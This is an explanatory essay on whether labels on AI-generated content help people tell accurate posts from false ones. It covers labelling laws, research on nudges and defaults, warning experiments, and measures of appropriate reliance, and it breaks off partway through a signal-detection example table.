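# Do warning labels help people calibrate their trust in AI-generated content?

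## The question and the labels people see

AI content labels are notices that platforms, publishers and software makers attach to text, images, audio, video or chatbot answers. Some identify the content as machine-made, and others warn that it may be wrong. Most don't stop readers from opening, believing or sharing it. Labels became more common after 2022, when cheap tools for producing fluent text and realistic pictures reached the public, and European law has required several kinds since August 2026. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels improve people's judgement.

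Suppose a woman scrolling through local news sees two posts. One correctly reports that the city library will open on Sundays from January, and the other falsely reports that the council has voted to close the city's only maternity ward. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, wrote both posts, and both carry the same small "AI-generated" tag.

The tag might make her slow down and check the council's website, leaving her more confident in the library story and more doubtful about the ward story. Or it might make her doubt both posts equally. Suppose that without tags, she gives the library story a 70% chance of being true and the ward story 50%. If the tags help her tell the posts apart, her estimates might move to 80% and 30%. If they only make her warier of AI, both estimates might fall by twenty points, to 50% and 30%, leaving the gap between the true post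 and the false one unchanged. The false post ends at 30% either way, so a researcher who showed people only false posts would record the same success in both cases.

Psychologists call the ability to tell accurate content from inaccurate content discernment, and they have formal measures for it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the content's reliability. If a label lowers trust in accurate and inaccurate content alike, it has worked as a source cue, meaning that readers have judged the content by who or what produced it.

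That is sometimes reasonable. If AI-written posts in her feed were false more often than posts by people, doubting all of them a little more would make her beliefs more accurate on average. But she would also doubt the library's accurate post, and the tag still wouldn't help her tell which of the two posts is false, because it is the same on both.

### The notices in use

The tag in this example is an AI-origin label, which concerns how someone made the content. The best-known real example is probably Meta's. In 2024 the company began putting "Made with AI" on pictures on Facebook and Instagram when it detected technical signals in the file or when the uploader declared the use of AI. Photographers complained that the tag appeared on real photographs after light retouching, and in July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which a user can tap for details. Later that year it moved the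 notice into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited. AI's role in making a picture is a matter of degree, but under the original wording a holiday photograph with a lamp post brushed out could get the same label as a picture of an entirely invented beach.

A veracity label addresses whether the claim itself is true. Facebook started adding one in December 2016 to stories that outside fact-checkers had disputed. These labels are slow to apply and open to argument because someone has to investigate the claim first. In 2025, Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with notes that users write and rate.

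Some notices give information about both how content was made and whether it is likely to mislead. For example, in 2020 Twitter introduced a "Manipulated media" tag for altered or fabricated footage that people were sharing deceptively.

Chatbots carry a standing disclaimer instead. OpenAI has long printed a line near ChatGPT's text box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The line is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Like the tag on the library and ward posts, it can help only by making people check, because it doesn't show which answers need checking.

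The last kind, provenance data, is a machine-readable record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Users normally have to ask to see it. Under the Californian law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large online platforms must, from 1 January 2027, detect such data in the content they distribute. Their interfaces must indicate whether the data identifies an item as generated or substantially altered by AI, or as captured by a device such as a camera. Platforms must also let users inspect the record on the platform, through a link to another site or by downloading it.

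### Origin, truth and error

These notices bear on different questions: how the content was made, whether it is true, and whether the system that produced it can make mistakes. Readers who know the answer to one still know very little about the others. For example, a language model can summarise a court ruling correctly, and a person writing without any software can lie about it.

A provenance record describes a file's origin, which doesn't establish whether its message is true. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), California's rules require the hidden mark in an AI-made file to convey the provider's name, the name and version of the system, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. An accurate infographic and a fraudulent one would carry the same kinds of information. Lawmakers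 have a practical reason to favour this sort of information, because the company that runs an image generator can add it to every file automatically, which nobody can do with a verdict on whether the file's message is true.

Public language tends to conflate the two. When California's governor signed a batch of AI bills in September 2026, the announcement, Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), grouped the transparency measures under the heading "Know what's real. Know what's AI."

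The slogan is partly right for pictures, because people take a photograph as evidence that an event happened in front of a camera, and a wholly generated image is not such evidence. But whether a picture is AI-generated doesn't reliably show whether it is misleading. A genuine photograph of a flood from ten years ago is misleading when posted as this morning's, and no AI-origin label would apply to it. An AI-made diagram of how a flood barrier works may be perfectly accurate.

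There is some evidence that viewers treat a label about how an image was made as a warning that it is misleading. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, six of which contained AI-generated or AI-altered content, and asked whether the events in them had actually occurred. One group saw no labels, another saw the label "AI-generated", and a third saw "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief in the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, a modest shift compared with how widely answers varied. So the neutral label had much the same effect as the accusation. This may be reasonable for images, because a scene drawn by a machine probably did not happen. It would be much less reasonable to infer that a text is false because AI wrote it.

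### Who requires labels in December 2026

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act sets the transparency rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide the duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that could pass for authentic, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

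The exceptions affect what a reader can conclude from a label or its absence. Text needs no label if it has undergone either human review or editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can print an article that a model drafted and an editor checked without labelling it. Only readers who know this rule can infer slightly more than origin from the European text label, because text that must carry it has not met that standard of human oversight.

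The Act does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, so a neighbour who posts an AI-written rumour about the maternity ward has no duty under it to disclose that AI wrote it. Platforms that merely host other people's material are not deployers either. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks, but Article 50 does not require it. The article requires disclosure that AI is involved, but it does not require a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes or the familiar advice to check important information.

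AI systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the EU's marking rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed the code when the rules took effect. Under the code, deployers can mark their content with a shared EU icon or an equivalent, and can have the disclosure read aloud where nothing can be shown on screen, according to Addicting Info's explainer *How to label AI-generated content*.

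China required labels earlier, under rules that its internet regulator and three other agencies issued in March 2025 and that have been in force since that September. The rules require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and grade their own notices by the strength of the evidence, so a user may see that an item is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated, or only suspected to be. The grades show how confident the platform is about an item's origin, and an item confirmed as AI-generated may still be entirely accurate.

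In September 2026, California's SB 1000 removed the state's requirement that large AI providers offer users the option of a visible label, with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster. The law amended the AI Transparency Act, keeping the requirement for hidden marks and replacing the free AI detection tool with a free tool for verifying those marks. It also extended the Act to any publicly accessible generator in the state, removing the earlier threshold of a million monthly users. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, according to the National Law Review, so it would not apply to either of the two posts about the library and the ward.

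| Rule | What it provides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Notice that a chatbot is an AI; visible labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks | In force since 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones |
| China, labelling rules | Visible and hidden labels | In force since 1 September 2025 |
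| California, providers | Hidden marks and a free verification tool | In force since 2 August 2026, in revised form since 30 September |
| California, large platforms | Display and inspection of provenance data | From 1 January 2027 |
| California, makers of cameras and other recording devices | Option to embed provenance data | From 1 January 2028 |

The United States has no general federal requirement to label AI-generated content. By Addicting Info's count, thirty states had laws on election deepfakes by May 2026. These laws usually require a disclaimer on deceptive synthetic media during a set period before a vote. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok require users to disclose realistic AI content they upload. Much of the labeling people see in their feeds therefore depends on the uploader's honesty.

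### What a label is supposed to achieve

Lawmakers and companies want labels to serve different aims, and sometimes a single document contains more than one. The most modest aim is to tell people where content came from and let them judge it for themselves. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Californian act, said "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe" in a press release titled *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), which gives the start date a day early. The European Commission's guidelines also speak of informed decisions, but they add that transparency should reduce the risks of impersonation, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, which is a claim about what people will end up believing. Platforms also want to slow the spread of bad material, and some cover a doubtful image until the user clicks, which adds a small delay but leaves the choice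 to the user.

A label can meet one of these aims and miss another. Hidden provenance data may help a journalist trace a forged recording without helping the thousands who heard it and never checked the data. A tag that halved the sharing of every AI-written post would slow the spread of the maternity ward rumour, but it would slow news of the library's new hours just as much.

*Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an American experiment in which researchers gave more than 1,500 people an AI-written argument about one of four policy questions, including geoengineering and salaries for college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The labels changed who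 people thought the author was, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy, how accurate they judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it.

The label informed people about the messages' origin but had no measurable effect on persuasion or sharing. The flat accuracy ratings don't show that participants failed to spot falsehoods, because the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand before anyone saw them. Participants who rated an accurate text as accurate, whatever its label, were judging well. Testing whether a label helps people doubt what they should would require showing them false messages alongside true ones.

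## What makes a label choice-preserving, and how strongly defaults and warnings steer

A small "AI info" tag and a grey cover over a picture both leave people free to look at it, but the cover hides it unless they remove it. People tend to stay with the default, so a cover may reduce viewing and sharing without people learning anything about the picture.

### What counts as a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in their 2008 book of that name. They defined a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be cheap and easy to avoid. For example, a canteen can nudge its customers by putting fruit at eye level, but ceasing to sell crisps isn't a nudge because it removes an option.

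A choice-preserving label is a notice that informs or warns people about content but leaves them free to view, believe and share it. If it predictably changes what they do, it is also a nudge. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?*, a study of how people respond to messages about what others do, gives two examples of notices that are nudges, a hotel sign about previous guests reusing their towels and traffic-light labels on food. Many other nudges, such as placing fruit at eye level, carry no information.

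Online content produces harder cases. Suppose the false post about the maternity ward comes with an AI-generated picture of a locked hospital door. An "AI info" tag on the picture passes Thaler and Sunstein's test because it removes no options and takes no money or effort to ignore. A red warning reading "False information" passes for the same reasons, though it might frighten people or make them embarrassed to share the post. A label can therefore put a lot of emotional pressure on people and still count as a nudge.

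A cover that users must click to remove reverses the default, so the content stays hidden if they do nothing. One click takes little effort, so the cover is still a nudge, although the effort may add up for someone who sees fifty covers a day. A cover that required a login or proof of age would be much harder to call a nudge.

A full-page warning that appears before a website opens makes people choose between going back and continuing. It preserves that choice if both buttons are in plain view. If the designer hides the continue button behind a "Learn more" link, some people won't find it, so the warning blocks them from the site.

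Removing a post from recommendations is even harder to call choice-preserving, because users can't click through to a post they don't know exists. If they can easily find a setting that restores such posts, the removal is a default like any other. Without that setting, they can still search for the post, but they can't choose to have the platform recommend it.

### Deezer's two defaults

The music streaming service Deezer has labelled AI-generated music since June 2025. It also automatically keeps tracks that its software identifies as AI-generated out of algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists, according to its 13 October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer promises to add an on/off toggle before the end of 2026. Users who switch it on will no longer find fully AI-generated tracks and albums, or the related artists, in search results.

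By default, Deezer leaves AI tracks out of a listener's recommendations, but she can still find and play them through search. The toggle will let her change what search shows and change it back at any time, so it clearly preserves choice. The announcement doesn't describe a similar setting for returning AI tracks to her recommendations.

Deezer's default kept more than 42 million tracks out of recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026, and the service now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Such tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. The default's contribution to that small share is unclear, because Deezer has no comparison group that got AI tracks in its recommendations, and most new tracks by unknown artists find few listeners anyway. Up to 85% of AI tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, so their real audience was smaller than their share of streams suggests.

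The default can't have taught anyone to recognise AI music, whatever its effect on listening. Deezer commissioned an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025, and 97% couldn't tell the difference in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. In the same survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Past research on defaults suggests that a smaller share will use the toggle, because it stays off until someone turns it on.

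### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists have proposed three explanations of why people tend to keep defaults, and Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) tried to test them against each other in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. The simplest is that keeping the default takes no effort, so a user who is scrolling quickly leaves the cover on the picture of the hospital door.

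People may also treat the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, assuming that the platform had a good reason to cover the picture. This effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted the designer. Someone who thinks the platform's moderators are biased might click to see a picture because the moderators covered it.

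The remaining explanation is that people treat the default as a reference point. They compare other options with what they already have, and they generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In another experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, simply describing a policy as the status quo made it more attractive. When a picture is already covered, opening it feels like a departure from the norm.

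The researchers had two trained coders rate how likely each default study's design was to trigger each of the explanations. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw more endorsement or a stronger reference point. The effort ratings had no detectable relationship to the size of the effect. That is weak evidence against effort, because the coders were guessing at what participants were thinking and few of the studies had deliberately varied how hard it was to switch. Real policies differ a lot in how hard they make switching. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

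Other evidence suggests that effort does matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled studies of friction, meaning the small amounts of time, effort or attention that an action requires. Some interventions removed friction, and others added it, which behavioural scientists call sludge. Changes in effort had the largest average effect, about 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for changes that targeted attention. Results varied enormously between studies, so neither average reliably predicts the effect of a particular cover or button.

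An information label depends on more steps than a cover does. In their experiments for *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) used a five-stage model from research on security warnings. People must notice the warning, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to heed it, and then act as intended. If 60% of users notice a label, 70% of those understand it and 70% of those believe it, only about 29% have taken in the message, before anyone has decided what to do about it. A cover can work without any of these stages except perhaps the first, because someone who scrolls past without reading the notice still hasn't seen the picture.

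### How large the effects are

Some of the best-known results on defaults are very large. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default and 42% did when not donating was the default. With no default, 79% chose to donate, so almost all of the forty-point gap came from the default against donating, and the default in favour added only three points. White also describes a pension study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan that enrolled them automatically, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

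Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of this kind, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default raised its share by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showing no clear effect and two showing a clear effect in the opposite direction. White notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent default effects than early studies did.

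Nudges as a whole look weaker, and researchers disagree about how much weaker. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which they described as small to medium. That average depends on which results researchers and journals chose to publish. If a hundred teams test a notice that does nothing, a few will get results that look like a success by chance. If only those results are published, anyone who averages the published studies will conclude that the notice works.

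Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data to correct for that bias. They combined several statistical models, giving more weight to those that best predicted the data. Some models estimate how much likelier a study was to be published if its result was favourable. Others test whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, a common sign of selective publication. After the correction, the overall average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and the data no longer favoured an average effect, though they didn't favour its absence either.

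The overall average combines types of nudge with different results, and the difference matters for labels. Mertens and colleagues had separated nudges that change the information people get from those that change the structure of the choice, including defaults. The average effect of information nudges fell from 0.25 to 0.00, and the data were about 34 times more likely if the true average was zero than if it was not. The average for structure nudges fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, so it remains unclear whether their true average is above zero.

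This result is much less favourable to defaults than that of Jachimowicz and colleagues. They had also checked for publication bias, using an older method that fills in results that seem to be missing, and concluded that, if anything, larger effects were missing. They warned that such checks are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. The structure category also includes changes to the range of options and to the effort they require, so the corrected figure of 0.12 is not a new estimate for defaults, but it is a reason to be cautious about 0.68.

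Government trials avoid the problem of selective publication if someone keeps a record of all of them. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public agencies. There were 126 trials, covering 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, from about 17.5% to about 19%. The average rise for nudges in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap, and that differences in the nudges themselves explained most of the rest.

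The 1.4-point effect may be a better guide to labels than to covers, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults from their sample. The effect is also not negligible, since on a platform with a hundred million users it would change what 1.4 million people do, at very little cost per person.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly found small average effects again. Tim Kaiser, Juliane Kloidt, Jutta Mata and Ralph Hertwig pooled the results of 269 meta-analyses on health, finance and sustainability, according to their abstract in RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025). The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 standard deviations after correction and stayed clearly above zero, but it covers financial incentives and training as well as nudges. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate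 climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from studies that tried to change household and individual behaviour without offering incentives. The corrected average was zero overall and practically zero for studies that only gave people information. The evidence was inconclusive for the eleven estimates that the dataset classed as nudges.

| What the researchers pooled | Average before correction | Average after correction | What the corrected data favour |
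|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |
| Nudges that change information (Maier and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.00 | An average of zero |
| Nudges that change the structure of a choice (Maier and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| Climate measures without incentives (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.00 | An average of zero |
| Climate information (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.00 | An average of zero |
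| Climate nudges (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.17 | Undecided |
| Incentives, nudges and training together (Tim Kaiser and colleagues, in RePEc) | 0.17 | 0.06 | A small positive average |

*Averages are in standard deviations, and a positive number means a change in the intended direction.*

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about why small studies report larger effects. If it is because unsuccessful small studies go unpublished, it makes sense to discount the successful ones, as the correction does. But small studies might also have larger effects because their researchers could take more trouble over each participant. Hardaker and colleagues' result depends heavily on which explanation is assumed. When they removed the models that treat the pattern in small studies as a sign of bias, the average effect was 0.06 and the data no longer favoured zero. *Emotion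 Beyond Bias*, a review that covers research on nudging, describes the same sensitivity in a synthesis of fourteen earlier meta-analyses. The average effect there was 0.27 before correction, 0.29 under one set of corrections, and 0.004 under a correction for small-study effects.

Many nudges could work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the effects Mertens and colleagues collected were positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centred near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire and that researchers left those results unpublished. That may be true, but most nudges might instead have tiny positive effects and a few have large ones. The published data can't settle which is right. Replication Index used the type of model that Maier and colleagues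 used to calculate an average effect of 0.26 among nudges that work in the intended direction.

This is a fair criticism of the headline "no evidence for nudging", and Maier and colleagues agree that some nudges might be effective. But it is less useful to a platform designing a new label, because the platform doesn't know in advance whether that label will work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) state the practical conclusion in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, though they allow that defaults may be an exception.

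None of these averages measures how AI labels affect belief. Most of the studies measured outcomes such as meals, savings, medical appointments and energy use. They suggest only that giving people information often changes their behaviour very little, and that changing what happens when they do nothing is more likely to change it. A good test may also need a large sample. Hardaker and colleagues calculated that reliably detecting an effect of 0.028 standard deviations, the average in their largest studies before correction, takes at least 40,100 observations.

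### Full-page warnings

Kaiser and colleagues compared notices that people can ignore with ones they can't. They took the idea from web browsers, which used to show small security warnings that most people missed and now show a full-page warning before a suspicious site. A study of more than 25 million such warnings found that they kept users away from malware and phishing sites roughly 75–90% of the time.

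In a laboratory experiment, forty students searched Google for four facts, and on two of the searches they saw a warning that a website contained disinformation. For half the students, the warning was a line of text with a red icon beside the search result. For the others, it was a full red page that appeared after they clicked. The text warning had little effect, and students clicked on the result anyway in 33 of 40 cases. Students shown the full-page warning continued to the site in 18 of 40 cases.

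Most of the in-page warnings failed at the earliest stages of the model. Thirteen of the twenty students who got them didn't realise they had seen a disinformation warning, and four of the twenty hadn't noticed anything. All twenty students in the other group noticed the full-page warning, but only twelve understood it. Seven took it for a warning about a virus or some other danger and quickly went back without reading the text.

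The researchers then ran a larger online experiment to find out why the full-page warning worked. They recruited 238 American crowdworkers, showed each of them two full-page warnings during simulated searches, and paid a bonus for correct answers. People visited a second source in 86% of searches with a warning, compared with 19% of searches without one. Some of the eight warning designs explained that the site contained false or misleading information, while the crudest showed only a skull and crossbones and the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous."

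The clear warnings did not outperform the crude one, which suggests that the warnings' effect did not come from the information they gave. Among liberal participants, understanding averaged 1.41 for the clearest design and −1.94 for the crude one, on a scale from −2 to 2. Yet people visited another source after 87% of their encounters with the clearest design and 85% of their encounters with the crude one. The results for conservatives were similar, and the most frightening designs did no better than the least frightening.

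Kaiser and colleagues suspected that friction was responsible. Some students in the laboratory had said they would rather pick another source than read the warning and decide whether to believe it. But the researchers did not test friction directly, and a simple count of clicks doesn't support this explanation. In the online experiment, participants could dismiss the warning and open the page with one click, whereas going back meant choosing another result. If friction was the cause, it must have come from the interruption and the need to make a decision.

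There are other explanations. The crude warning scored high on fear and the clear ones scored low, so fear could have driven people away after the crude warning and information after the clear ones, with similar results. Any full-page warning may also suggest that somebody has a reason for stopping you, much as a default implies a recommendation. The comparison was also imprecise, because only 39 encounters with the clearest design came from liberals and 25 from conservatives.

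The warnings in this experiment appeared in front of real news articles that contained the correct answer. The researchers counted a warning as successful when people looked elsewhere, so a successful warning sent people away from a useful page. This did little harm, because other results gave the same answer and 81.5% of participants got all four questions right. But the search results included no false articles, so the experiment couldn't show whether the warnings helped anyone tell good sources from bad. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether such warnings lead to more accurate beliefs.

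### Seeing less and judging better

A default can change what people see without changing how well they judge it. Suppose 1,000 people see both AI-written posts, and 700 believe the true one about the library while 500 believe the false one about the maternity ward. If the platform then covers both posts, 300 people uncover each, and they believe each post at the same rate as the whole group did, 210 will believe the true post and 150 the false one. The cover has prevented 350 people from believing a falsehood, but it has also kept 490 from learning when the library opens.

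Now suppose fact-checkers have looked into the ward story and the platform covers only that post. Then 700 people believe the true post and 150 believe the false one. This much better outcome comes from the fact-checkers' work, and the users' own judgement has not changed. If a friend sends them the ward story in a private message, without a cover, they will be as likely to believe it as before.

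Covers can still be useful, since most people have no time to investigate every post and relying on a competent fact-checker is often sensible. But a fall in views, clicks or shares is poor evidence that a label has calibrated anyone's trust. Surveying only the people who uncovered a post doesn't solve this problem, because curious or suspicious users may be more likely to click, so the cover could change who ends up in the sample.

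### The autonomy objection and boosts

Philosophers have objected that nudges work by bypassing people's reasoning. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that a government that exploits flaws in people's decision-making takes away some of their control over their own choices, even if it forbids nothing. Rational persuasion doesn't do this, because it gives people a reason they can examine and reject. A platform that covers pictures expecting that users won't bother to click to see them is open to the same objection.

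Defenders of labels can argue that a label such as "AI info" is a form of persuasion, because it gives readers information and lets them decide what it is worth. That argument is convincing when people read and understand the label. It is much weaker for the seven students who left after seeing a disinformation warning because they thought it was about something like a virus. The warning changed what they did by giving them a false belief. Another student in the same experiment went back and tried to reach the site after realising that the warning concerned disinformation and not malware, so in that case better understanding made the warning less effective.

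The evidence suggests that nudges don't need to bypass reasoning to work, which weakens the objection to them. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they are deciding automatically or deliberately, or have been told about the nudge. So a platform could openly explain why it covers certain pictures and probably lose little of the effect. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that there is credible evidence that nudging is much less effective than its supporters thought. A nudge that barely works poses little threat to autonomy, but it also brings few benefits to weigh against the objection.

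Friction can even encourage reasoning, for example when software makes users give their own answer before it shows them an AI's advice. Whether a design is ethical therefore depends more on how people are likely to use the delay than on whether there is one.

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff have promoted an alternative they call a boost, which trains a skill that people can use for their own ends. For someone who reads local news online, a boost might be a short lesson in checking a claim on the council's website or finding where a picture first appeared. One difference between the two approaches is that a boost's effect can outlast the intervention. A cover normally stops having an effect when the platform removes it, but someone who has learned to check a claim can still do it on a different platform or with a message that carries no label.

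Boosts require more from people, who have to take time for the lesson and then make the effort to apply it whenever they see a doubtful post. Those who most need the skill may be the least inclined to learn it. The average that Tim Kaiser and colleagues calculated is limited evidence of how well boosts work, because it combines them with nudges and incentives. Like a label, a lesson can also make people suspicious of everything they read, including the post about the library.

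## What calibrated trust means and how to measure it

To tell whether people are judging posts better or just doubting them all more, researchers need a definition of well-placed trust and a scoring method that counts mistakes about true posts as well as false ones. The definition comes mostly from research on automation, and the scoring method from wartime studies of radar operators.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

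Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something people do, such as following a chatbot's advice or sharing a post. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. People can rely on a source without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides following the advice is still the best option.

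How much people say they rely on AI is only loosely related to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A survey showing that a label lowers trust is therefore weak evidence that people will act differently.

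*The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) traces the idea of calibrating trust to what a system can do back to work from 1987. Lee and See used "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. Believing the false maternity ward post because it reads fluently would be misuse, and dismissing the library post because of its AI tag would be disuse.

Trust can be calibrated on average without helping a user judge a particular answer. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a user who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right is calibrated, but she is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look at whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice in each case. They call reliance "appropriate" only if a person with AI advice performs better than either the person or the AI would alone.

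### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues' method requires people to answer each question twice, before and after they see the AI's advice. Only disagreements count. If the person and the AI gave the same answer from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. The method produces two measures:

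- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer, out of those in which they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of those in which they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a reader is initially wrong about ten posts that a chatbot classifies correctly, and she changes her answer on six after seeing the chatbot's. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she is initially right about five other posts that the chatbot gets wrong, and keeps her answer on four, her relative self-reliance is 80%. Each number means little without the other, because someone who always follows the chatbot scores 100% on AI reliance but 0% on self-reliance, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

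Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice.

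A relative self-reliance of 72% means that people still switched to the AI's answer in 28% of the cases where it was wrong. They switched in 30% of the cases where it was right. They were almost equally likely to follow good and bad advice, so they seem mainly to have stuck with their first answer.

Other participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI. They switched in 39% of cases where the AI was right and 31% of cases where it was wrong, so the highlighting may have helped a little, although the rise from 30% to 39% was only just statistically significant. Their final accuracy was 56%, on a task where guessing would give 50%. Neither group met the standard for appropriate reliance.

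Explanations can also raise one measure at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, so people followed more of the AI's correct advice but also more of its incorrect advice. An overall score can hide this kind of change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. It warns against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because their effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right.

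*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they agreed when the AI was right. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowdworkers, so the results may not apply to a doctor or an editor using AI at work.

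### Signal detection

Readers usually see a post in a feed together with its label, so researchers have no earlier judgment to compare with the one readers make after seeing the label. Researchers can instead show labelled posts to one group and unlabelled posts to another, and ask both groups which posts are true. Signal detection theory is one way to score the answers. Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static, and one who reported every blip would miss no planes but raise many false alarms.

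The theory assumes that each post gives a reader an impression of how true it is. True posts seem truer on average, but impressions vary, so some false posts seem truer than some true ones. The reader accepts every post that seems truer than a certain cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion. Her discernment depends on how far apart her impressions of true and false posts are, and her response bias depends on where the cut-off is.

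If the task is to pick out true posts, accepting a true one is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The usual measures of discernment and response bias are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70% and about −0.52 for 30%. A d' of 0 means that readers accept true and false posts equally often, and higher values mean better discernment. A positive c means that readers reject true posts more often than they accept false ones. (Some researchers count spotting a false post as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d'.)

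Suppose that readers who see no labels accept 70% of true posts and 30% of false ones. Their d' is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05, and their c is 0. A platform then tests two labels:

| | True posts accepted | False posts accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
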